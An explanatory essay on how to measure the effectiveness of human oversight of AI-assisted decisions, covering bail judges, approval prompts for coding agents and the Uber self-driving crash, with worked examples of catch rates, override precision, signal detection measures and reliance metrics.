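# Measuring human oversight of AI-assisted decisions: attention, intervention accuracy, learning and cognitive load

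## What reviewers of AI decisions do, and four questions about their work

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system recommends or does and step in when it goes wrong. Courts, hospitals and software companies rely on it, and some laws require it, including the European Union's AI Act for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. An organisation can therefore appoint, train and pay someone to watch a system and still have no effective oversight.

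A reviewer is the person who can accept, change or stop what the AI proposes. An override is the reviewer's decision to reject or change the proposal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues surveyed 86 deployed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

### Three arrangements

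In the oldest arrangement, the AI recommends and a person decides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, who decide whether a person under arrest goes free before trial. The judge receives a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. A formula computes the scores from age, criminal record, pending charges and similar facts. The report also contains information the formula does not use, such as a description of the alleged offence or an officer's note about signs of mental illness. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. They may override the recommendation for any reason, and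 they do so in 18% of cases overall, about 12% of the time when the algorithm recommends release and more than half the time when it recommends detention.

A coding agent, by contrast, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and some of those commands can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes Claude Code's cautious default, which was to ask the programmer for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Programmers can face dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on most individual and team plans would send these requests to an automated check instead. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

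The AI may also act without asking while a person monitors it. Uber tested self-driving cars this way in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver behind the wheel, until one of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 miles per hour. She had spent 34% of her time in the vehicle glancing at her phone, SiliconANGLE (2019) reported. The car's software delayed its planned braking for one second, to prevent violent reactions to false alarms, and handed control to her too late. Yet when police re-enacted the scene at the same time of night, the test driver could see a person standing at the spot from at least 194 metres away, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. At the speed of the crash, a car covers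 that distance in about eleven seconds.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes approving from monitoring by the person's causal role. An approver must consent before the process can produce a decision, whereas a monitor can only divert a process that runs by default. By this test the bail judge is also an approver, but the judge decides the case with advice, while the programmer consents to an action that the agent has already composed.

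In practice, people combine these arrangements. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits for an agent in advance, plan with it, watch it work and inspect the result afterwards. Which errors they can catch depends on the stage at which they review the work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command.

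### Presence and effectiveness

Suppose one programmer approves a command after three seconds without reading it, and another approves the same command after two minutes working out which files it will touch. The log shows the same approval for both. Monitoring leaves even less evidence, since a driver watching the road and one watching a phone both produce a blank record until something happens. Baum and Laux observe that a monitor who watches and rightly does nothing makes no difference to that particular output, although such watching makes up much of effective oversight.

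Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. The company then gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which it had replaced one ordinary prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and 910 of them approved it. Anthropic published this result in support of its automated check, and the testers had no project of their own at stake, so the exact share may not apply to working programmers. But in an ordinary log, those 910 approvals would look the same as approvals of harmless commands.

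*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) goes further and argues that a gate people routinely pass "supplies no oversight at all". That is a little too strong, since 143 of the testers did refuse. Routine approval is more worrying where lives are at stake. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who formally made each military targeting decision but approved the systems' outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified the target.

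An organisation can at least check whether its reviewers have what the job requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, self-control (which a drunk or exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. The driver in Tempe had a steering wheel, a brake and a view of the road. The NTSB also faulted Uber for ineffective oversight of its vehicle operators; the company had no adequate way of making sure that they were watching.

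### Ground truth and the AI's error rate

Evaluators can tell whether review works only if they know which of the AI's outputs were wrong. They score both the AI and the reviewer against the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case. The AI's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong by that standard. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the error rate is 5%.

Even this one number allows a crude test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This argument holds only over enough cases. If errors occur independently at a rate of 1%, a run of 50 outputs has about a 60% chance of containing no errors (0.99^50), so a reviewer who overrode nothing may have done everything right. Over 500 outputs, that chance falls below 1%.

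A high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns. In the example of 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors, a reviewer who overrides 50 recommendations may have found every error, but one who picks 50 at random will, on average, override 2.5 errors and 47.5 correct recommendations.

Ground truth is much harder to establish for some decisions than for others. For code, an experimenter can write hidden tests that the program either passes or fails. For bail, Angelova and colleagues could see whether defendants missed court or were arrested again only if the judge had released them. Judges may therefore hear about it when they wrongly release someone, but they never find out that they needlessly detained someone.

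Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, faced the same problem in Utah. Judges there made the first bail decision online, using the charges, a short sworn police statement, any criminal history they chose to look up and, for randomly selected defendants, a risk score. The researchers obtained all the material the judges saw, but they could not observe what a defendant who received cash bail would have done without it. Some defendants would be rearrested with or without cash bail, and some would not be rearrested either way. For others, cash bail prevents a new offence or even causes one. The right decision depends on which of these is true of the defendant, and researchers can only estimate that statistically, under assumptions.

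Establishing ground truth also requires choosing a goal. The law in the mid-Atlantic city gives bail judges the narrow goal of releasing most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. Sentencing judges may pursue several goals at once, so two competent people can disagree about what counts as an error.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead a reviewer to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. But some of what looks like bias is a sensible way to save effort. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short or when the system had been doing well. On the last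 of these, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less as evidence of reliability builds up is reasonable only while the effort saved outweighs the harm that checking would have prevented, and people are badly placed to notice when it no longer does. Some interviewees recognised their lapse only after an obvious failure, such as a citation to an article that did not exist.

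Vigilance decline is a separate problem. Laboratory studies going back to Mackworth in 1950 found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Half an hour is not a safe limit, however. The driver in Tempe had been operating the car for about 19 minutes before the crash, according to the NTSB. These studies concern passive watching, whereas approval prompts require a response every time. Reviewers who answer them are not idle in the same way, and the more likely problem is that they gradually stop reading before they click.

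The half-hour limit is one step in a larger argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary running because something unusual is happening. But skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer have the skill to take over. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to acquire it.

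Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions in real time, and the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called monitoring such a system "an impossible task". She also doubted the usual remedies. An alarm can draw attention to a fault, but someone must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

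Bainbridge argued from studies of plant operators and did not test the claim as a whole. It fits the car in Tempe almost exactly. It fits bail judges less well, because they read about every defendant, could decide without the score, and have information the algorithm lacks. Programmers fall somewhere in between, but the claim may come to fit them better: one of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". The argument also has a gap, because a reviewer can be useful without being better than the AI overall. The reviewer only has to recognise some of the cases in which the AI is wrong without spoiling too many of those in which it is right, and researchers can measure whether a given reviewer can do that.

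### Four questions

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for organisations to measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, cognitive load and recovery, not just whether an approval step exists. Four questions cover much of this. Does the reviewer focus on the decisions that matter most (attention allocation)? Are the reviewer's overrides and approvals correct (intervention accuracy)? Does the reviewer get better with experience (learning)? Does the work demand more than the reviewer can sustain (cognitive load)?

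The answers to the four questions depend on one another. Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds for each answer. Many participants tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others had a better experience concentrating on borderline cases or on places where the AI tended to award too many points. Reviewers with too much work give each decision less attention and miss more errors. They can partly make up for this by choosing well what to check, but they can only do that after learning where the AI goes wrong.

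Reviewers can gain that knowledge from experience if they find out which of their approvals were mistakes. Without that feedback, they learn only that approving is quick and seems to have no bad consequences, and their reviews can get worse. A single measure is therefore easy to misread. Review times may fall because reviewers are becoming more skilled or because they are becoming careless, and a reviewer who reports a light workload may have stopped reading.

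Measuring reviewers' work is different from measuring the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will produce decisions that are 95% right without having improved any of them. The AI's accuracy also does not determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

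Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people, whereas over-reliance (accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right) are behaviours. Trust doesn't always match behaviour, since a reviewer may distrust a system but approve its output because the queue is long, or trust it and still check every expensive case. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish how vigilant people feel, what they visibly do, and whether their checking could reveal a fault. In their experiment with 36 participants who supervised a coding agent, people were often highly confident while missing defects with no outward sign.

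## Intervention accuracy: how to score overrides and approvals

When a person reviews an AI's output, the output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it. Evaluators who have the ground truth can sort a reviewer's decisions into these four categories, and most measures of intervention accuracy are ratios of the counts.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers A and B each see all 1,000 answers and override 80.

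| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (100 cases) | A: 60, B: 20 | A: 40, B: 80 |
| AI right (900 cases) | A: 20, B: 60 | A: 880, B: 840 |

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer overrides. It is 60% for A and 20% for B. Override precision is the share of overrides that fall on AI errors. It is 75% for A (60 of 80) and 25% for B (20 of 80). The false override rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. It is 2.2% for A (20 of 900) and 6.7% for B (60 of 900).

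With only two possible answers, each override turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The final decisions are therefore right in 940 cases with A (880 + 60) and 860 with B (840 + 20), compared with 900 for the AI alone. A raises accuracy from 90% to 94%, while B lowers it to 86%. Both override 8% of cases, so an organisation that tracked only the override rate would rate them the same.

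B does better than chance, though. Someone who overrode 80 answers at random would, on average, correct 8 errors and spoil 72 correct answers, lowering accuracy to 83.6%. B can tell wrong answers from right ones to some extent but still does harm, because right answers are so much more common.

For yes-or-no decisions, evaluators can fill in the table from the AI's accuracy, the override rate and the final accuracy. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how. Correct and false overrides add up to the override rate, and the difference between them is the change in accuracy. A's override rate is 8% and A's gain is 4 points, so correct overrides make up 6% of all cases and false ones 2%. The paper applies this method to an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. One group of participants overrode 14.1% of its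 recommendations and ended up 61.5% accurate, so their correct overrides made up 4.1% of all cases and their false ones 10.0%. Their precision was 29%, slightly worse than the 33% expected if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override.

The same arithmetic gives a test for excessive intervention. If a reviewer overrides the AI more than twice as often as it errs, false overrides must outnumber correct ones, so the reviewer cannot improve on the AI's accuracy even by catching every error. For an AI that is 90% accurate, the limit is an override rate of 20%.

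Final accuracy alone is a poor way to compare reviewers, because most of it comes from the AI. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) quantify this problem for tests in which candidates may use an AI. If submitting the AI's own output succeeds with probability c, and the candidate succeeds with probability P, each test item carries only 1 − c/P of the information about the candidate that it would carry without the AI. This model would also fit a reviewer who raised accuracy from 90% to 94% without changing any correct output to a wrong one, and each case would then carry about 4% of the usual information. Luck can easily obscure a signal that weak. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated that a reviewer who randomly overrides 5 of 100 outputs from an AI that is 60% accurate has about a 31% chance of scoring higher than the AI.

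### Break-even precision

How precise must a reviewer's overrides be before they do more good than harm? Let M be the cost of leaving an AI error in place, F the cost of spoiling a correct output and p the override precision. The average override saves pM and costs (1 − p)F. These are equal when

p = F / (F + M).

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the break-even precision is 50%, so correct overrides have to outnumber false ones. A's precision of 75% is above that threshold, and B's 25% is below it. The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) were also below it. Their AI was right on 75% of trials. They overrode it on 30.5% of all trials, with 20.8% being trials where it was right and 9.7% trials where it was wrong. Their precision was therefore 32%, and final accuracy dropped to about 64%.

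Break-even precision changes a lot when the two kinds of mistake cause different losses. If the loss from a missed error (M) is nine times the loss from a false override (F), break-even precision is 10%, and B becomes a useful reviewer. For a programmer who approves an agent's commands, refusing a harmless command may waste a minute, while approving a destructive one may wipe out days of work, so refusals could be worthwhile even at 1% or 2% precision. If F is three times M, break-even precision rises to 75%, and A only just breaks even. Handling each override also takes work, and counting that work as an additional loss W raises break-even precision to (F + W) / (F + M).

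A wrong override can also do more harm in one direction than the other. A bail judge may detain someone the algorithm would release, or release someone it would detain, and few people think the two mistakes are equally bad. A single precision figure for the judge would combine them, so it is better to keep separate tables for recommendations to release and recommendations to detain, each with its own break-even point.

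High precision doesn't prove that a reviewer is doing well either, so it has to be read alongside the catch rate. A reviewer who overrides one glaring error and accepts everything else has a precision of 100% but, in the example above, a catch rate of 1%.

All of this assumes that overriding a wrong output corrects it, but when there are more than two options, the reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. When the model was wrong, participants who rejected its suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. If a share r of overrides of wrong outputs produce the right answer, and all wrong final answers are equally harmful, break-even precision becomes 1 / (1 + r), which is 78% when r is 28.9%. These were hard questions,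 so r should be higher in ordinary work. But counting every override of a wrong output as a success will overstate what the reviewer achieved, so evaluators should also record whether the final answer was right. The problem doesn't arise when blocking the output is enough to prevent harm. For example, a programmer who refuses to let an agent delete a database doesn't have to propose a better command.

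### Discrimination and the override threshold

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of everything will catch more errors but also wrongly change more correct outputs, without getting any better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of this ability and of the reviewer's general tendency to override.

The theory treats each AI output as arousing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two sets overlap like a pair of neighbouring bell curves. The reviewer overrides whenever suspicion passes a certain level, the override threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

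d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate).

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(2.2%) is −2.01, so d′ is about 2.3. For B, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(6.7%) is −1.50, so d′ is about 0.7. A reviewer who cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones at all has a d′ of 0.

The threshold comes from the same two numbers:

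c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)].

A value of 0 puts the threshold midway between the two curves, and a higher value means the reviewer must be more suspicious before overriding. A's threshold is 0.88 and B's is 1.17, so B is somewhat more reluctant to override. B makes as many overrides as A only because so many correct outputs look suspicious to B.

Peh and colleagues use this theory to score tasks in which people check an AI's work. It also yields the best threshold for a given reviewer, which depends on the AI's error rate e and on the two costs:

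best c = (1 / d′) × ln [ ((1 − e) / e) × (F / M) ].

If a missed error and a false override do equal harm and 10% of outputs are wrong, the best threshold for A is 0.97, close to A's current one. For B it is 3.3, so high that B would practically never override. Telling B to be more careful about accepting would make things worse. B should either approve everything or learn to recognise errors. But if a missed error does nine times as much harm as a false override, the best threshold for both reviewers is 0. B would then override 63% of the errors and 37% of the correct outputs. If a false override counts as one unit of harm, the total per 1,000 outputs would fall from 900 with no review to about 670.

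The formula also shows that override precision can fall when the AI improves, even if the reviewer does not change. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and A keeps the same catch rate and false override rate. In 1,000 cases, A now catches 6 of 10 errors and wrongly overrides 22 correct outputs. Precision drops from 75% to 21%, and A's overrides lower accuracy from 99% to 97.4%. If missed errors and wrong overrides are equally harmful, A now needs much stronger grounds for overriding. Comparisons of override precision between teams or years can therefore mislead when the AI's error rate differs.

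Experimenters can mistake a change in how readily people override the AI for better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, final accuracy rose from 61.7% in the first condition to 66.9% in the fourth, but the share of the AI's errors that participants overrode fell from 44% to 36%. This is almost exactly the difference that would be expected if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When an AI is right three times out of four, agreeing with it more often in this way raises accuracy.

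Whether discrimination or the threshold needs fixing varies from task to task. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, fitted a signal detection model to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects that included skin cancer, news headlines and rearrest. (They count following correct advice as a hit, rather than catching wrong advice, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of the threshold.) In a task about spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate, so people could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. In a task about the sentiment of book reviews, people alone were 88% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People's readiness to accept advice was already close to neutral, so only better discrimination would have helped them much.

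The method has three limitations. If a reviewer catches every error or makes no false overrides, z is infinite. Evaluators usually fix this by adding half a case to each count and one case to each total before computing the rates. The formulas above also assume that a reviewer's suspicion varies as much among correct outputs as among incorrect ones, which a single pair of rates cannot test. Finally, the catch rate is calculated only from the AI's errors, which may be few. Catching six errors out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which is one reason some evaluators plant known errors among the real outputs.

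### When the reviewer answers first

The override table does not show what the reviewer would have decided without the AI. An accepted correct output may mean that the reviewer judged the advice well, or only that the reviewer already thought the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer each case, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They score only cases in which the first answer and the advice differed and one of the two was right:

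Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their initial answer, out of those where that answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. They leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agreed because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, nobody can tell from those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

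Suppose reviewer C answers 1,000 yes-or-no cases before seeing the output of an AI that errs in 100 of them. In 100 cases, C is wrong at first and the AI is right. C switches in 70 of these, so relative AI reliance is 70%. In 50 cases, C is right and the AI is wrong. C keeps the right answer in 40 of these, so relative self-reliance is 80%. In the AI's other 50 errors, C made the same mistake independently and saw no reason to change it. C's catch rate is only 40%, because C corrected 40 of the AI's 100 errors. Relative self-reliance is higher because it leaves out the errors that the reviewer and the AI share, which nobody in the process will notice.

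Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures by asking 200 people recruited online to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice 30% of the time and rejected wrong advice 72% of the time. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, participants switched to correct advice 39% of the time, a marginally significant increase, but rejected wrong advice about as often as before. However, in an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) found in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that none of the explanation styles they tested improved any form of reliance compared with advice without explanations.

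People's reluctance to switch looks more robust. Across their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues estimate that people who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The AI was right more often than the person in these disagreements, so keeping the first answer caused more errors than it prevented. The testers who approved a plainly dangerous command made the opposite mistake. The order of events may explain some of the difference, because people who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it. In an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues that Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed, people who had to answer first followed the AI less and were less accurate than people who saw its advice straight away. So asking for a first answer makes reliance measurable, but it can also change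 how much people rely on the AI.

Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI answer independently, with a second person settling any disagreement. In a simulation using the existing data, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. However, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. An organisation that cares about overall accuracy would prefer the new arrangement, but one that employs reviewers to stop rare and serious AI errors might not.

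### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers agree that people should follow good advice and reject bad advice, but they disagree about what to count. For example, a doctor might read a scan as healthy, see that the AI also reports it as healthy, and keep the finding, although the scan shows a tumour.

The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final decision, so the case counts as over-reliance because the doctor accepted wrong advice. Under the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, the case is left out of the score because the AI did not change anything. The dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues is based on whether technology pushes people towards better or worse decisions. Under this view, the case is "detrimental reliance", while "detrimental over-reliance" is reserved for a doctor who had seen the tumour and then deferred to the AI.

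Schemmer and colleagues argue that it makes an ethical difference whether the AI's advice led someone to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. That is a good reason to use their measures to study how advice affects people, but a weaker reason to use them to judge oversight. A reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, and the patient's tumour goes undetected in either case, so the traditional count is closer to what an organisation needs to know.

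Casolin and colleagues express the dominance view as odds ratios. Automation bias compares the odds of abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one with the odds of keeping it. Reviewer C abandoned the right answer in 10 cases out of 1,000 and kept it in 40, which gives (10/990) × (960/40), or 0.24. A ratio above 1 would mean that C abandoned right answers for wrong advice more often than C kept them. Detrimental algorithmic aversion compares the 30 cases in which C kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with the 70 in which C switched to the right one, and comes to 0.41. When these cases are a small part of the total, the two ratios give almost the same information as relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. For example, C's automation bias of 0.24 is close to 20% divided by 80%.

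The term "over-reliance" causes more trouble than the choice of view, because papers define it differently and a published rate means little without its denominator. C accepts 60 of the AI's 100 errors, so over-reliance is 60% by the traditional count. C also gives up 10 of the 50 right answers that the AI contradicted, which makes the rate 20% by another count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) divides those 10 cases by all 150 of C's initial disagreements with the AI, which gives 6.7%. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the term to anyone who accepts a larger share of outputs than the AI gets right. By that definition, A and B both over-rely, since they accept 92% of the outputs of an AI that is 90% accurate.

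Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experimental studies of appropriate reliance and found no consensus. Ten studies took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Final accuracy was the most common metric, used in 16 studies. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, which does not measure whether they were right to agree.

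The participants are a bigger problem for anyone applying these findings at work. In 20 of the 22 studies they were lay people or crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, and almost half the studies used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI. Most measured one-off encounters rather than the months over which a reviewer gets used to a system. The formulas still apply to professional work, but the typical values may differ because a judge or radiologist knows more than a crowd worker, has more at stake and sees far more cases.

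### Loss from relying too much and loss from poor discrimination

The measures so far count right and wrong answers. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definitions of reliance mix up two problems: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it in the wrong cases. They measure how much a person loses from each, compared with the best that anyone could have done.

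Their method also needs the person's own answer. It treats the final decision as a choice between that answer and the AI's, and defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. It then compares four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right.
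- The constrained benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The last score is the real person's own.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. Fifty are routine, and the AI is right in 90% of them. The other 50 are unusual, and the AI is right in 30% of those and the person in 70%. Always following the AI gets 60 cases right, which is the baseline. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the routine cases and the person in the unusual ones and gets 80 right, so good judgement could add at most 20 correct decisions.

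The real reviewer follows the AI in 60 disagreements, 40 routine and 20 unusual, and gets 64 cases right. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI 60 times would do so in all 50 routine cases and 10 unusual ones, and would get 76 right. Following the AI too often therefore loses 4 correct decisions (80 − 76), a reliance loss of 20% of the possible gain. Following it in the wrong cases loses another 12 (76 − 64), a discrimination loss of 60%. The remaining 20% is the reviewer's gain over the baseline. A warning not to trust the AI so much could recover at most 4 cases, while teaching the reviewer to recognise unusual cases could recover 12.

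Guo and colleagues re-analysed three published experiments and changed the diagnosis of what had limited people's performance. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI help with law school admission questions and suspected that explanations did not improve results because they led to over-reliance. The re-analysis showed that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this had very little effect on their performance. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another, Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them. However participants behave, such an experiment can hardly show whether people add anything to an AI.

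The benchmark is hard to estimate. If every case is different, as when the cases are texts, an ideal decision-maker fitted to the data can appear to know each outcome. That makes the benchmark too high and exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, then grouped similar cases to get a cautious one, and their conclusions held. An organisation with a few hundred reviewed decisions would struggle to do the same, but it can learn much of what it needs from d′ and the threshold.

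### Matching the measure to the arrangement

When people see the AI's advice before deciding, as bail judges do, the override table is the natural starting point. It doesn't require them to give an answer before seeing the advice, and the organisation can set a break-even precision for each type of recommendation. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do require that first answer, so the procedure has to change. For a random sample of scans, a hospital could ask radiologists to record their own reading before they see the AI's. This would show how much the advice changes their minds without slowing down the other scans. In bail and similar fields, some cells of the override table stay empty because nobody observes the outcome.

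For approving an agent's actions, the important figures are the catch rate and the false override rate, and missed errors and false overrides have very unequal consequences. Override precision is the easiest to measure, because there are few refused requests and someone can review them afterwards. The catch rate is much harder to measure, because the missed errors are scattered among thousands of approvals. Programmers often correct an agent instead of refusing its action. The evaluator should then judge whether the corrected result was right, for the same reason as with multiple-choice questions.

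Written work such as reports or summaries fits the table least well. Raees and Papangelis point out that existing metrics score whether people accept or reject answers with a fixed ground truth, which generative AI output often lacks. One workable approach is to break a document into checkable claims and score the reviewer on each. This captures factual errors but misses poor arguments and important omissions.

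A person who monitors a running system makes no decision on most of what it does. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring, too, as a signal detection task, in which the person searches for cues that something is going wrong. They ask whether those cues are available in time as well as whether the person notices them. A missed error is not evidence of poor discrimination if the display never showed the problem. The score also has to account for timing. The safety driver in Tempe began to steer, but far too late, and any sensible scheme would count that as a miss. Evaluators can record the share of dangerous events in which the person acted early enough to prevent harm, and the number of unnecessary interventions per hour. To calculate a false override rate, and therefore d′, they also need to count the occasions on which the person rightly did nothing. This requires dividing the monitoring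 time into intervals, and the result will depend on how long those intervals are.

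## Were the overrides right? Evidence from courts, public services and offices

In real work, evaluators often lack the ground truth they need to score overrides. Sometimes it is available only months later or depends on someone else's judgement, such as a social worker's decision about whether a family needs help.

Other outcomes are selectively observed, meaning the decision under review determines whether anyone sees them. A detained defendant, for example, cannot miss a court date. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges detained someone against the algorithm's recommendation in about 10% of all bail cases and released someone against it in about 9%, so more than half of the overrides have no outcome to score. Guessing the missing outcomes does not help, because the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether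 all the detained defendants would have behaved well or all badly.

### How other judges' cases fill the gap

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges worked rotating shifts in a court that runs day and night. Among people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determined which judge each person faced.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends may simply have a more cautious threshold for overriding it, which is little evidence of skill. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared that group with the 80% to whom the algorithm gave the lowest risk scores. Any difference in misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) then comes from the choice of whom to release.

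The judge will have detained some of that 80%, however, so we can't observe whether they would have misbehaved if released. Other judges' cases help to estimate this. Suppose one judge released everyone with a low score. Because cases were assigned at random, that judge's low-score defendants resemble other judges', and their records show how often such people misbehave when released. Few judges release everyone, so the researchers took all defendants below a given score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They then fitted a straight line and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%. By this estimate, 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if released, compared with 13.8% of those the algorithm recommends releasing.

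Repeating this for other scores gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%. If a judge releases 80% of defendants and 17% of those released misbehave, the algorithm's rate would be about 13.8%, so the judge's choices added 3.2 percentage points. Choosing defendants at random would also do better than this judge. It would give a rate of 14.7% at any release rate, because a random group is, on average, as risky as the whole population.

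Estimates for single judges are noisy. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a lottery, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

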